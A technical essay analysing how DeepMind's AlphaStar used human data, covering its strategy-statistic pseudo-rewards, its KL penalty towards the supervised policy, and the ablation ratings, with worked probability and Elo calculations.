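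The number of types determines how often an agent played without any pseudo-reward. If each type is switched on or off independently for a whole game, the probability that all k types are off is 0.75^k.

| Pseudo-rewards active in a game | With two types | With four types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 32% |
| One | 38% | 42% |
| Two | 6% | 21% |
| Three or four | | 5% |

If the types of pseudo-reward were instead switched on or off together, 75% of games would have none, however many types there were. In all these cases, an agent with active pseudo-rewards in one game would often play the next one only to win.

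What the agent learned from these rewards also depends on whether it could see z when they were off. In the main text, Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent either receives z and a reward for following it, or trains unconditionally and chooses its own strategy. This suggests that the agent saw z only when it was rewarded for following it. It could then learn to play both with and without z, as it had in pretraining, when the developers sometimes set z to zero. If z was hidden exactly when no pseudo-reward was active, the agent would train unconditionally in 56% of games with two independent types of pseudo-reward and in 32% with four.

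But the description does not fit well with reward types that switch on and off separately. In some games, the agent would be rewarded for its build order but not for its cumulative statistics. The article does not explain whether the agent would then see all of z or only the build order.

Suppose instead that the agent always saw z and had no way of knowing which rewards were active. It could not play differently in the two kinds of game, so it would have to maximize the average:

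E[R] = R_0 + 0.25 · Σ_i w_i R_i

where R_0 is again the result of the game, now with a weight of 1, and the sum covers only the pseudo-rewards. For the policy that the agent should eventually learn, this is the same as having every reward active in every game at a quarter of its weight. The 25% would then only determine how strongly the agent was drawn towards z, and would not give it separate practice in playing freely.

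In the earlier air strategy example, choosing aircraft over ground units lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.6. If the agent can tell that the pseudo-rewards are active, they must total more than 0.6 to make the air strategy worthwhile. If it can't tell, they must total more than 2.4 when active, because they are active only a quarter of the time. Winning and losing differ by only 2 in reward, so in a game with active pseudo-rewards, the agent would gain more by following z and losing than by ignoring z and winning.

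The weights are therefore important, and the article does not give them either. Suitable weights also depend on the scale of the distances. With one point for each correct item, a complete build order would be worth 20 points, ten times the difference between a win and a loss. The developers must have chosen a scale and weight that kept the pseudo-rewards in proportion to the reward for winning, but their choice could have made the pseudo-rewards anything from a slight preference between equally good openings to the agent's main goal in the first few minutes. The article also does not compare the 25% setting with other probabilities.

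### Which agents received the rewards

The article is unclear about whether exploiters received pseudo-rewards. In the part on exploration, Vinyals and colleagues write that they trained the main agents with pseudo-rewards. In the part on the league, they write that the three types of agent differ only in their opponents, when the league stores a copy of them, and how likely they are to reset. Taken literally, this would mean that exploiters received pseudo-rewards as well.

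It is more likely that only the main agents received the pseudo-rewards. The statement about exploration is specifically about these rewards, while the statement about the league is part of a description of matchmaking and may omit other differences. This reading also fits the agents' roles. The main agents needed to keep a broad range of strategies, but a reward for following a randomly chosen human strategy would often lead a main exploiter away from the weakness it had found.

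If this is right, the exploiters developed their strategies without any reward for following z. Human play still influenced those strategies, because the exploiters kept restarting from the supervised policy. But the exploiters would have discovered only strategies that helped them win.

### How the target can mislead

In principle, an agent can easily exploit the rewards for cumulative statistics. If the human in the sampled game won with a fleet of twenty aircraft, the agent can satisfy the corresponding entries by constructing the necessary buildings and producing a single aircraft. It can then use its remaining resources for the ground army it already uses well, and would get almost no practice in the strategy that the reward was supposed to preserve. The build order limits this only in the opening, because it ends after 20 items.

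An agent that started without any training might well discover this trick. AlphaStar was less likely to, because its supervised policy had learned from people who usually build more than one of a unit after paying for the technology, and the KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from such habits. The reward for winning could discourage a token aircraft if the money was better spent on a second one, or encourage it if the agent was much better with ground units.

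Neither Vinyals and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues, in their account of mini-AlphaStar, report an agent gaming the statistics in this way. This is weak evidence that it never happened. Vinyals and colleagues do not report how closely the agents' games matched the z they had been given, or how many units of each kind the agents built when z included only one or many. The replays DeepMind published with the AlphaStar article come from the online games against people, in which the agents had no z to follow. Checking would require comparing conditional training games with the human games from which their targets were taken.

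A target can also mislead the agent even when the agent follows it faithfully. People adapt their plans to their opponents, but the agent can't tell from z alone which parts of a plan the human chose in advance and which were responses to the opponent. For example, a player who sees invisible units coming will build something that can detect them. An agent that later samples this game earns a reward for building the same thing, even if its own opponent has no invisible units.

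The length of the human game causes a similar problem. Suppose the sampled game ended after five minutes because the player's early attack succeeded. The entries for advanced units are all 0, since the player never needed them. If the agent's own early attack fails and the game goes on for twenty minutes, it will need some of those units to win. Each new kind it builds increases the Hamming distance, so if that reward is active, the agent has to give up pseudo-reward to play well.

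Both problems arise because z stays the same throughout the game. If the agent scouts the enemy base and discovers that a large air attack is coming, it should probably change its plan, but the target does not change. The agent can still respond, since z is only an input and the network chooses every action. Fighting, retreating and scouting do not affect either distance. But changing what it builds may reduce its pseudo-reward, and the more weight the developers put on following z, the worse the threat has to be before a change of plan is worthwhile.

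In training, this rigidity may be acceptable for the sake of variety, particularly as each reward was inactive in 75% of cases. In a match against a strong human, it would only be a disadvantage, because the agent would commit to a plan before seeing anything of its opponent. Vinyals and colleagues do not explain why they used the unconditional policy in the ladder games, but this is an obvious reason. With z set to zero, the agent could choose an opening that suited the map and the opponent's race, then change its plan according to what it saw.

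The unconditional policy shares all its parameters with the conditional one, so behavior learned from following a fixed plan could still have carried over to it. Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that AlphaStar's heavy use of human data makes an agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. They did not test this, and they described their own agent's final performance as "not ideal", so their agent is weak evidence of what AlphaStar would have learned with less human data.

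Limited evidence suggests that AlphaStar remained weak at reacting to its opponents. The LessWrong essay *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* discusses a later series of show matches in which AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, four games to one. It praises AlphaStar's economy and its early and mid-game battles, but judges that AlphaStar still had not mastered scouting, reactive defence or the late game. This is one observer's impression of five games, and training towards fixed targets is only one possible cause. Scouting is also hard to learn from a reward at the end of the game, because it helps only if the agent later makes good use of what it saw.

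## Penalizing departures from the human policy

The pseudo-rewards do not depend on how an agent moves its army, places its buildings or times its attacks, and each type was inactive in three quarters of games. The KL penalty covers the rest of the agent's play, because it compares the agent with the supervised policy at every decision.

### Scoring the agent's own games

Vinyals and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two copies of the supervised policy. They trained one as the agent and kept the other frozen as a reference. As the agent played, the reference computed its own action probabilities for the same situations but never acted on them. The overall loss included the KL divergence between the two policies, along with losses for winning and for the pseudo-rewards, and a standard entropy term that keeps a policy from becoming too predictable.

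In pretraining, the KL divergence compared the policy with a single recorded action, so only one term of the sum remained. Here both sides are full distributions. Suppose that in some situation the reference expands its economy with probability 0.9 and attacks with probability 0.1, while the agent has come to do each half the time. Then

KL(π_sup ‖ π_θ) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

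At the start of reinforcement learning the divergence is zero everywhere, so the penalty has an effect only once the agent has changed.

The network chooses an action in parts, so the two policies can be compared one part at a time instead of over all 10^26 possible actions, which are too many for any computer to sum over. Even a target location has only 256 × 256 = 65,536 options.

An agent that rarely attacks in a given situation learns very little about attacking there from the results of its games. The penalty for departing from the human policy still gives the agent feedback on attacking, because the penalty doesn't depend on the result and covers every option, including those the agent did not choose.

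The last layer of the network gives each option a score and then turns the scores into probabilities. For the divergence above, the penalty pushes the score of option a upwards in proportion to

π_sup(a) − π_θ(a)

Suppose the agent's probability of attacking in a certain kind of situation has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, so it now attacks in one out of a thousand such situations. The penalty raises the score for attacking in all thousand, with a strength of 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099 times the penalty's weight.

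The supervised policy also takes z as an input, and the article does not specify which z the reference received during reinforcement learning. If it received the agent's own z, as seems natural, the penalty also encouraged the agent to follow that z. Given a z that includes aircraft, the reference assigns high probabilities to the actions that lead to aircraft, so the penalty would discourage the agent from ignoring those actions even in a game with no active pseudo-reward. If the reference had always received an empty z, it would have spread its probability over all the common strategies, and the penalty would have pulled the agent away from the one it was supposed to follow.

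### A teacher weaker than its student

Vinyals and colleagues describe this method as distillation towards an imitation policy and cite two 2016 papers on policy distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher. The idea comes from model compression, where researchers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large network or of several networks combined. Oriol Vinyals, the AlphaStar paper's first author, co-wrote a 2015 paper on this with Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean.

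Yekun (2019), in *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II*, summarizes one of the two papers, *Policy Distillation*. Its teachers were networks that had learned to play Atari games. The training data consisted of the teachers' observations during play and their estimated values for every action. Training a student to copy only the teacher's best action caused problems, because several actions are often about equally good. The alternatives were to train the student to match all the estimated values, or to turn the values into probabilities and minimize the student's KL divergence from them. A student that learned several games this way outperformed both its single-game teachers and a network trained on all the games together.

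AlphaStar's teacher was a much weaker player than its student. On the ladder, the final agents' average rating was about 2,350 points above that of the supervised agents. The teacher scored games that the student played instead of playing them itself.

Scoring the student's games helps with the compounding errors of imitation learning. In DAgger, an expert has to judge the situations that the learner gets into, and the frozen policy could do this automatically at every step. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared learning from the student's games with learning from the teacher's in 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, which are small mazes with rewards. Students that learned from their own games matched the teacher more closely in the situations they reached themselves, which are the ones that matter once the student plays alone. A teacher that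 nearly always makes the same choice visits few situations, so a student that only watches it never learns what the teacher would do elsewhere.

But AlphaStar's frozen policy was a poor substitute for an expert. It had itself learned by imitation, so it was weak in unfamiliar situations, a flaw Irpan had expected to be fatal in StarCraft. As the agents improved, more of their games must have reached positions that are rare in human replays, where the frozen policy's probabilities were little more than guesses.

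A student can surpass a weak teacher if the penalty's weight is modest, because small changes to many decisions can add up to a very different player. Suppose an agent matches the reference except where the reference is evenly split between two options, and there it chooses the better one 60% of the time. The divergence is only 0.02 for each such decision. If all 1,250 decisions in a game are like this, the total is about 25, so a typical game played by the agent is about e^25, or 70 billion, times as likely under its own policy as under the reference. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2025) similarly adds a distillation loss to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm so that a student can learn from a teacher and potentially surpass it.

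### The direction of the divergence

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. KL(π_sup ‖ π_θ), often called the *forward* KL, weights each option by how often the reference policy chooses it, while KL(π_θ ‖ π_sup), the *reverse* KL, weights it by how often the agent does. The table shows the penalty each would give for two opposite changes.

| Change in the agent's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
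|---|---|---|
| An action people choose 10% of the time falls to 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| An action people choose 0.1% of the time rises to 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The forward KL mainly penalizes the agent for dropping human actions, while the reverse KL mainly penalizes it for adding actions that people avoid. In the first row, as the agent's probability of taking the action approached zero, the forward KL would grow without limit, but the reverse KL would never exceed 0.11.

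The two penalties also differ in how strongly they restore an action that has almost disappeared. With the forward KL, the push on the score of the 0.1% action in the first row is 0.099, as calculated above. With the reverse KL, it is only about 0.005, and it shrinks to zero as the action's probability approaches zero. An agent trained with the reverse penalty could therefore lose a strategy almost completely and get very little push to recover it.

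Vinyals and colleagues write that they minimize the divergence "between the supervised and current policy", which does not specify the direction of the KL divergence. They leave such details to supplementary pseudocode and architecture notes. The forward KL is more likely because it is the usual choice in distillation. Czarnecki and colleagues, for example, use cross-entropy as their standard loss when the student plays the games, and this equals the forward KL plus a term that the student cannot change. The forward KL also suits the stated purpose of preserving strategic diversity, since it strongly penalizes an agent for dropping actions that the supervised policy takes, and a strategy disappears when an agent drops the actions that lead to it.

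The article also omits the penalty's weight. It describes a single KL term and does not mention an additional one for the opening minutes. An additional term would make sense, because players commit to a strategy early, and the article could easily have omitted it along with the weights.

### When people rarely choose the better action

The weight, written β here, determines how much reward the agent will give up to stay close to the reference. For the reverse KL, the best policy for a single decision has a simple formula. Let Q(a) be the expected result after action a, and suppose the agent maximizes

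J(π) = Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − β Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / π_sup(a) )

Since Q(a) = β log exp(Q(a)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / (π_sup(a) exp(Q(a)/β)) )

The quantities π_sup(a) exp(Q(a)/β) do not generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution

π*(a) = π_sup(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

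Z does not depend on the agent's policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π* itself:

π*(a) ∝ π_sup(a) · exp(Q(a)/β)

The agent takes the human probabilities as its starting point and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value.

Suppose people expand 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and that expanding has a value of 0 while attacking has a value of 1. With β = 1, the factor for attacking is e, or 2.72, and the best policy attacks with probability

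0.1 × 2.72 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.72) = 0.23

So the agent expands in 77% of cases, although attacking would always win. With β = 0.25, the factor is e^4, or 54.6, and the probability of attacking rises to 86%. But if people attack only once in a thousand such situations, the same calculation with β = 0.25 gives

0.001 × 54.6 / (0.999 + 0.001 × 54.6) = 0.05

In this last case, the agent would attack half the time only if the advantage of attacking were β log(0.999/0.001) = 1.73, which is most of the difference of 2 between losing and winning.

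The forward KL leads to a different policy. Maximizing the expected result minus β KL(π_sup ‖ π), under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(a) = β π_sup(a) / (λ − Q(a))

where λ is the number that satisfies the condition. The next table compares the two penalties for pairs of actions whose values differ by 1.

| Action | β | Best probability, reverse KL | Best probability, forward KL |
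|---|---|---|---|
| Better action, human probability 0.1 | 1 | 23% | 32% |
| Better action, human probability 0.1 | 0.25 | 86% | 78% |
| Better action, human probability 0.001 | 0.25 | 5% | 75% |
| Worse action, human probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.9% |

In the third row, the reverse penalty nearly rules out a winning action because people hardly ever choose it. The forward penalty keeps about a quarter of the probability on what people usually do and leaves the rest free for better actions.

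In the last row, the agent has good reason to give up the worse action. With the reverse penalty it would take that action about five times in a million, but with the forward penalty it would still do so nearly once in a hundred. Those extra attempts are valuable if the action opens a strategy that the agent has yet to practise, but if the action is an ordinary human mistake, the agent will keep making it. The penalty does not distinguish between these cases, because its only information about the action is how often people take it.

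These figures describe the policy that training would eventually reach with accurate values. Even under the forward penalty, an agent might never reach it, because it would seldom try the rare action and would at first use it badly, as with the aircraft in the earlier example. Starting from a human policy therefore makes unusual strategies hard to discover, whatever the penalty's direction. The direction matters more for whether the penalty discourages such a strategy once the agent can play it.

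### One decision at a time

The calculation above treats each decision separately. In a full game, an agent could also choose early actions that help it avoid later penalties. Whether it learns to do this depends on how the developers apply the penalty. Czarnecki and colleagues distinguish a loss, which changes the student's action probabilities at the current step, from a reward, which the student tries to accumulate over the rest of the game.

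Suppose the reference policy plays openings A and B equally often. B raises the expected result by 0.1, but playing it well requires unusual actions later, with a total divergence of 2. Let β, the weight on the penalty, be 0.1. If the developers subtract the penalty from the reward, choosing B gains 0.1 but incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the agent learns to prefer A. If they apply it as a loss at each step, the update to the opening choice includes only the divergence at that step. The agent shifts towards B, and the penalty takes effect only later, when the agent plays the unusual actions. The penalty could still affect the opening indirectly, because B would win less often if the penalty prevented the agent from playing it well.

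AlphaStar included the penalty as a term in its loss. Vinyals and colleagues list the KL divergence separately within the overall loss, and their training diagram labels it a KL loss. They describe value functions for winning and for each pseudo-reward, but none that predicts future penalties. An agent would need one to plan around those penalties.

This form is simple and gives immediate feedback, but Czarnecki and colleagues found a theoretical flaw in it. Changing the student's policy affects both its action probabilities in each situation and how often it reaches that situation, but the loss form accounts only for the probabilities. As a result, the updates are not the gradient of any function, so they don't steadily improve any single quantity.

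A student that only imitates, and can learn each situation separately, still ends up matching the teacher. Once it also learns from rewards, it can cycle forever. In one counterexample, the student has to behave the same way in two states that the teacher can tell apart. It might start by visiting the first state, where going left earns a high reward. The penalty for departing from the teacher pushes it to go right, which lowers the reward, so it switches to the second state. No penalty applies there, and the rewards push it to go left again. Because it then goes left in the first state too, that state becomes attractive again.

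Czarnecki and colleagues show that the problem can be removed by also giving the student, at each step, a negative reward equal to the loss in the next state, so that it takes future divergence into account. The AlphaStar article does not mention such a correction, and it is unclear whether AlphaStar needed one. The reference had the same architecture as the agents, which makes this exact mismatch less likely, and Czarnecki and colleagues note that researchers often force training to settle by other means, such as lowering the learning rate. A cycle of this kind would also be hard to distinguish from an agent's normal adjustment to the league's changing opponents.

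### What the penalty protects

Many StarCraft skills matter only occasionally. A player needs to detect invisible units only against an opponent who builds them, and if few opponents do, winning rarely depends on the skill. Meanwhile, every update made for another purpose changes the same network and may damage the skill. DeepMind (2019) says in the October post that AlphaStar uses distillation to prevent this kind of forgetting. Whenever invisible units appear, the penalty pushes the agent back towards a human response, whether or not it wins that game.

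The penalty acts only in situations that the agent reaches. If an agent stopped building aircraft, it would never fight air battles, and the penalty could not stop its skill in them from fading. The pseudo-rewards bring the agent into games with aircraft, where the penalty discourages it from forgetting how people use them. A penalty on choices in the opening also keeps the agent using some of these strategies, especially if the penalty is a forward KL.

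AlphaStar's interface gave it some abilities that people lack. It could aim at places outside its camera view more accurately, and it could select any set of units anywhere on the map, which people can do only less flexibly, by assigning units to groups in advance. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior", which it learned from human data.

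Choi, who worked on the interface, argues that interacting with a game in ways people don't distorts the game. His example is chess, which becomes largely a problem of brute-force search without a time limit. If AlphaStar had won its ladder games by commanding scattered units in ways no person could, the results would have shown little about strategy.

The explanation is plausible, since people rarely issue such commands and the supervised policy would have learned to give them low probabilities, but the evidence for it is weak. To support the observation that AlphaStar did not exploit the abilities, the article cites Dario Wünsch, a professional player and one of its co-authors. He found the agent's control excellent but not superhuman, and said it did not always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once. He did not say what caused this. The researchers published no comparison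 of how agents used the interface with and without the penalty, and the "human prior" also includes the starting parameters. If the penalty was a forward KL, it would have done little to stop a useful but inhuman command from becoming common. AlphaStar would then have avoided such commands mostly because of its starting point and the difficulty of discovering them by chance.

In another experiment, Vinyals and colleagues let agents act more often than AlphaStar's normal limit, and the agents became weaker. The researchers suspect that the agents spent more effort refining their control of units in battle and less learning diverse strategies. If so, human data alone did not keep the agents from exploiting extra speed, and the limit on actions helped prevent it.

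The penalty's main drawback is that it penalizes a discovery no person has made as much as a blunder that departs equally far from human play. The reference policy also stayed the same for all 44 days, however much the agents learned. If fine-tuning on expert games had already made some strategies rare, the penalty could not restore them, and with a reverse KL it would have made them harder to recover.

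## Measuring what human data added to playing strength

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's three uses of human data in an *ablation*, an experiment in which researchers train versions of a system with parts missing and compare them with the complete one. Repeating 44 days of league training for every version would have taken a great deal of computation, so they used a smaller setup. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. The setup included main agents but no exploiters, and each agent spent half its games on self-play and half on prioritized matches against past versions. Reinforcement learning stopped after 10^10 steps. At the full league's training rate of about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, that takes a little over two days, about a twentieth of the full training time.

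### The five ratings

The researchers gave each version an Elo rating based on 11,000 games. They assigned a rating of zero to a bot that never acts. On this scale, the game's built-in Very Easy bot is rated 418 and its Elite bot 603.

| Version | Elo | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | |
| Supervised policy, without reinforcement learning | 936 | 787 |
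| Reinforcement learning from the supervised policy | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and the strategy statistics | 1,540 | 140 |

This scale differs from the ladder's MMR, and also from the Elo scale in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, where AlphaStar's supervised agents happened to score 1,545.

The 787 points are the difference between imitation alone and reinforcement learning alone. Adding the human starting point to reinforcement learning raised its rating from 149 to 1,020, a gain of 871 points and far more than any other use of human data added.

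After ten billion steps of reinforcement learning without the KL penalty or the human statistics, the agent was only 84 points better than the imitation policy it started from. The same amount of training gained 464 points with the KL penalty, and 604 with both the penalty and the statistics.

Forgetting is one likely reason for the small gain. In self-play, an agent can get better at beating its recent versions while forgetting how to beat strategies those versions no longer use. A rating against varied opponents reflects both changes.

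Reinforcement learning may also have damaged the policy at the start. In pretraining, the network learned to predict human actions but not who would win, so the value functions presumably began untrained. Until their predictions improved, policy updates would have been noisy, and only the KL penalty would have kept them from spoiling what the policy had learned from people. Learning curves could help separate the two explanations, since early damage would show up as a drop in the first hours, but the article gives only one rating for each version.

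In the same setup, the complete agent still scored 1,145 when the researchers cut its action limit to a tenth, or about two actions every five seconds. This made it stronger than the full-speed agent that had only the human starting point. Adding both kinds of exploiters to the complete agent's training raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,824, twice the gain from the statistics. Part of that gain may also be due to human data, because exploiters start from the supervised policy and can reset to it.

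### What 140 points are worth

Vinyals and colleagues give two formulas for the probability that a player rated d points above another will win:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/400)) ≈ Φ(d/400)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The usual Elo formula, which underlies the common rating tables, has 10 in place of e. For d = 140, d/400 is 0.35, and the win probability is 59% with e, 64% with Φ and 69% with 10. The next table lists the same three percentages for each of the other two gains.

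| Gain | Formula with e | Normal distribution | Usual Elo formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (reinforcement learning from the supervised policy) | 55% | 58% | 62% |
| 380 (KL penalty) | 72% | 83% | 90% |
| 140 (statistics) | 59% | 64% | 69% |

The article presents its two formulas as approximately equal, but the win rates they give for the KL penalty differ by 11 percentage points. Another result in the article allows a rough check. The supervised policy is rated 333 points above the Elite bot, which implies a win rate of 70% under the formula with e, 80% under the normal distribution and 87% under the usual Elo formula. In Protoss against Protoss games, the supervised policy beat this bot 87% of the time before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards. The usual formula fits best whichever of these two policies the ablation used, so the e may be a misprint for 10. This is weak evidence, because a rating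 summarizes results against many opponents and may not predict any single pairing well.

Under all three formulas, an agent with the statistics would win six or seven out of ten games against one without them. This advantage is useful but clearly smaller than the one from the KL penalty.

The complete agent in the ablation was also much weaker than the finished AlphaStar. If we use the normal distribution for both scales, 400 Elo points equal 568 MMR points, so the agent's gain of 604 Elo points over imitation corresponds to about 860 MMR. On the ladder, the final agents averaged about 2,350 MMR more than the supervised agents. The two tests used different opponents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the ablation covers little more than a third of the improvement. The KL penalty and the statistics could have had a larger or smaller effect in the weeks of training that followed.

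### The test opponents

The ratings come from games against 57 opponents. Seventeen were the validation agents, which Vinyals and colleagues also used to track the full league's progress. They hand-picked a set of interesting strategies, such as a cannon rush or early aircraft, and fixed each agent's z to one of them, so each agent could specialize in one plan. They then trained them with reinforcement learning in a population that had main agents but no exploiters.

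The other 40 opponents were frozen Protoss players from the full league, namely the first 20 copies of the main agent and the first 20 of the league exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues describe these as the weaker players, but the league stored a copy of each main agent every 2 × 10^9 steps, so the twentieth copy had trained for about 4 × 10^10 steps, four times as long as the agents in the ablation.

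All of these opponents learned much of their play from human replays. According to DeepMind's October post, the league started only from agents trained by supervised learning, and the validation agents were designed to follow human strategies. The test therefore measures how well an agent plays against opponents that at least started out playing like people.

This test probably favours agents that prepared for human-like play. An Elo rating measures only overall strength, but a StarCraft agent can be good against some strategies and poor against others. In self-play, an agent trained with human statistics plays against copies of itself that also follow sampled human strategies. These opponents resemble the validation agents, which make up 30% of the test set. Some of the 140 points may therefore come from familiarity with these strategies rather than generally better play. An agent trained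 without the statistics might do equally well against strategies that people never use, but this test would hardly measure this.

AlphaStar was meant to beat people. Vinyals and colleagues wanted human data to help the agents explore and to make them robust against likely human play. Choi also points out that strategies an agent develops without interacting with people may be irrelevant when it plays against them. If the aim is to win on the ladder, an agent that can stop a cannon rush deserves a higher rating than one that has only seen strategies people don't use.

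This is a good defence of the choice of opponents, but it narrows the result. The ratings measure strength against agents descended from human play, which are only a substitute for people. Of the five versions, only the supervised policy and the complete agent had counterparts on the ladder. No agent trained by reinforcement learning without the KL penalty or the statistics played there, so there is no direct evidence of how much either one helped against human players.

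The choice of opponents is a much less convincing explanation for the rating of 149. The built-in Very Easy bot also never trained on human replays, yet it is rated 269 points higher on the same scale.

### Separating the components

The researchers added the components in a single order. An agent can start from the supervised policy or not, have the KL penalty or not, and have the statistics or not, but the ablation includes only four of these eight combinations. No agent started from the supervised policy and had the statistics without the KL penalty.

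Without that run, we cannot tell how much each component would have improved the rating on its own. Suppose adding the statistics first had raised the rating from 1,020 to 1,300. The KL penalty would then have added only 240 points to reach 1,540. The statistics would be credited with 280 points instead of 140, and would look more important than the penalty.

It is hard to guess how the order in which the two components were added affected their measured gains. Both encourage the agent to keep playing in ways it learned from people, so the statistics could also have produced some of the gain attributed to the KL penalty. But the statistics might also have helped less without the penalty, since a reward for building aircraft does little good if the agent has forgotten how to fight with them.

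The last step, which the article labels "Statistics z" without defining it further, also seems to combine several changes. It presumably includes both z as an input and the pseudo-rewards for following it. If the reference policy also receives z, the KL penalty changes too, and the agent could learn to follow z even without pseudo-rewards.

Isolating the effect of the pseudo-rewards would require an agent trained with z as an input but without any reward for following it. The article reports no such agent. The 140 points therefore cannot be attributed to the pseudo-rewards alone, and could be due mostly to the input z.

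It is also unclear whether the complete agent was given a strategy statistic, z, in its test games. AlphaStar played on the ladder without one. If the agent in the ablation did the same, the 140 points show that practice with human strategies improved its play even when it was free to choose its own. If the researchers gave it a sampled z in each game, they tested how well it could carry out plans chosen before the game began.

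The article also does not specify whether the researchers adjusted the other settings for each version. A learning rate that works well with the KL penalty may be too high without it, because the penalty prevents large changes to the policy. If they kept the complete agent's settings throughout, the versions with missing parts were at a disadvantage, and the ablation overstates what those parts contributed.

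The small setup could have made the statistics look either less or more valuable than they were in the full league. An agent that meets only Protoss opponents on one map needs fewer strategies than one that meets all three races on several maps, so the statistics may have been more valuable in the full league. But the full league had exploiters, which exposed the main agents to strategies they might otherwise have stopped seeing, and this could have made the statistics less necessary. The researchers published no run with exploiters but without the statistics.

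### Chance differences between training runs

With 11,000 games per rating, luck in the test games adds little error. If an agent wins about half its games, the standard error of its win rate is roughly 0.5 percentage points, which corresponds to less than ten Elo points under any of the three formulas.

However, these games measure only the strength of a particular trained network. Training the same version again with different random choices would produce a different network and possibly a noticeably different rating. The article shows no error bars for the ablation and mentions no repeated training runs.

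Vinyals (2019) reports in the *Reporting Summary*, a methods form that the journal publishes with its articles, that all the ablations together used around 20 million games. At 11,000 games per rating, that would be enough for about 1,800 ratings, but the article shows only about twenty. Many of the games were probably used to compare whole populations of agents, which required results for every pair of players. Under "replication", Vinyals describes nine runs with three races that showed no significant deviation. These appear to be the ladder tests, in which each race played at three stages of training, rather than the ablations, which used only Protoss.

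Several pairs of similar agents in the same set of experiments had similar ratings, which is some indirect evidence that training was fairly consistent. The complete agent scored 1,540 with its normal action limit and 1,536 with half of it. Agents scored 1,411 with twice the normal limit and 1,392 with no limit. Such close ratings would be surprising if chance often moved a rating by 100 points. But these are only a few pairs, and agents without the KL penalty could vary more than agents with it.

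The effects of the human starting point and the KL penalty are probably too large to be due to chance. The 140-point gain from the statistics likely reflects a real improvement, although its true size could be quite different. The 84-point gain from reinforcement learning without the penalty is the least certain, and a second run might have shown no improvement over imitation.

### Learning without human data

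Vinyals and colleagues conclude that human data was critical for good performance with reinforcement learning. The evidence is strong for their algorithm and amount of training. After 10^10 steps, the agent without human data still had a lower rating than the Very Easy bot. The final AlphaStar agents waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations, or about 1,600 steps in a ten-minute game. At that pace, 10^10 steps is roughly six million games.

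Self-play may have made the start of training especially difficult. An untrained agent is unlikely to destroy all of its opponent's buildings, even if the opponent is untrained too, and an agent that almost always draws has little to learn from.

The rating of 149 does not show whether the agent had stopped improving or would have improved with more training. In problems like this one, an agent may make almost no progress for a long time and then improve quickly once it starts to win some games. Even a run of 44 days would have been only about twenty times as long, and the researchers published no run of that length without human data. Their statement that an agent trained without human data has almost no chance of developing successful strategies is stronger than this experiment supports.

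The ablation also does not compare human data with other kinds of help. As far as the article describes it, the agent without human data learned only from wins and losses. The researchers could have given it intermediate rewards, as OpenAI did in Dota 2, or had it play against weak scripted bots before self-play. Either might have raised its rating well above 149 without human replays.

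## Checking whether the agents stayed strategically diverse

An agent's rating can rise while its play becomes narrower, so the Elo gains from human data do not show whether AlphaStar kept a broad range of strategies. Vinyals and colleagues published several other relevant measurements, but they are hard to compare because diversity can be a property of one agent or a whole league, and AlphaStar's developers changed how they pursued it during 2019.

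### A different goal for each agent

The preliminary version, which beat two professionals in December 2018, relied on differences between agents. According to DeepMind's January announcement, each agent in that league had its own learning objective. One agent might have to beat a particular competitor, while another might have to beat many competitors by building more of a particular unit. These objectives changed during training.

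Strategies in the league changed too. Early agents favoured risky attacks, such as quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templar (invisible soldiers). Later agents dropped these and tried other strategies, such as building more workers than usual at a base or sacrificing two Oracles (a type of aircraft) to disrupt the opponent's economy.

DeepMind chose the agents for the matches from the league's *Nash distribution*, the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit. Irpan notes that a different agent played each game. After his 0–5 loss, the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said he had seen different strategies in almost every game. Because he faced five different agents, his remark shows that the league contained several strategies, but not that any one agent varied its play.

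Irpan thought this arrangement had a natural advantage. If the best way to play StarCraft is a mixture of strategies, it is easier to maintain a group of agents that can each play part of the mixture than a single agent that can play all of it. He said some of his friends wanted to see one agent play a long series against a professional, to find out whether a person could learn to exploit it.

In the version that played on the ladder, a single network for each race played all the games, so any variety between games had to come from that network. AlphaStar's developers now encouraged this variety by sampling z from human games.

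The two methods have different weaknesses. An agent could satisfy AlphaStar's cumulative statistics with one token aircraft, but it can't do this with an incentive to build more of a unit, which rewards quantity. However, researchers have to choose the units themselves, and a preference for one unit is much less than a full strategy. The agent may also build too many of the unit. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, lists choices that professionals would question, including very large numbers of Disruptors. Their explosions also hurt the player's own troops, and AlphaStar did damage its own army with them. The report does not explain why the agents built so many, but a standing reward for Disruptors would produce this behaviour.

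A sampled human game supplies a whole opening and a combination of units that somebody played. Sampling also preserves how popular each strategy is among people. If one human game in a thousand contains a certain strategy, and the developers sample games evenly, the agent receives that strategy as a target in about one conditional game in a thousand. With hand-set incentives, researchers can devote an entire agent to an unpopular unit. DeepMind published no comparison of the two methods.

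### What diversity can mean

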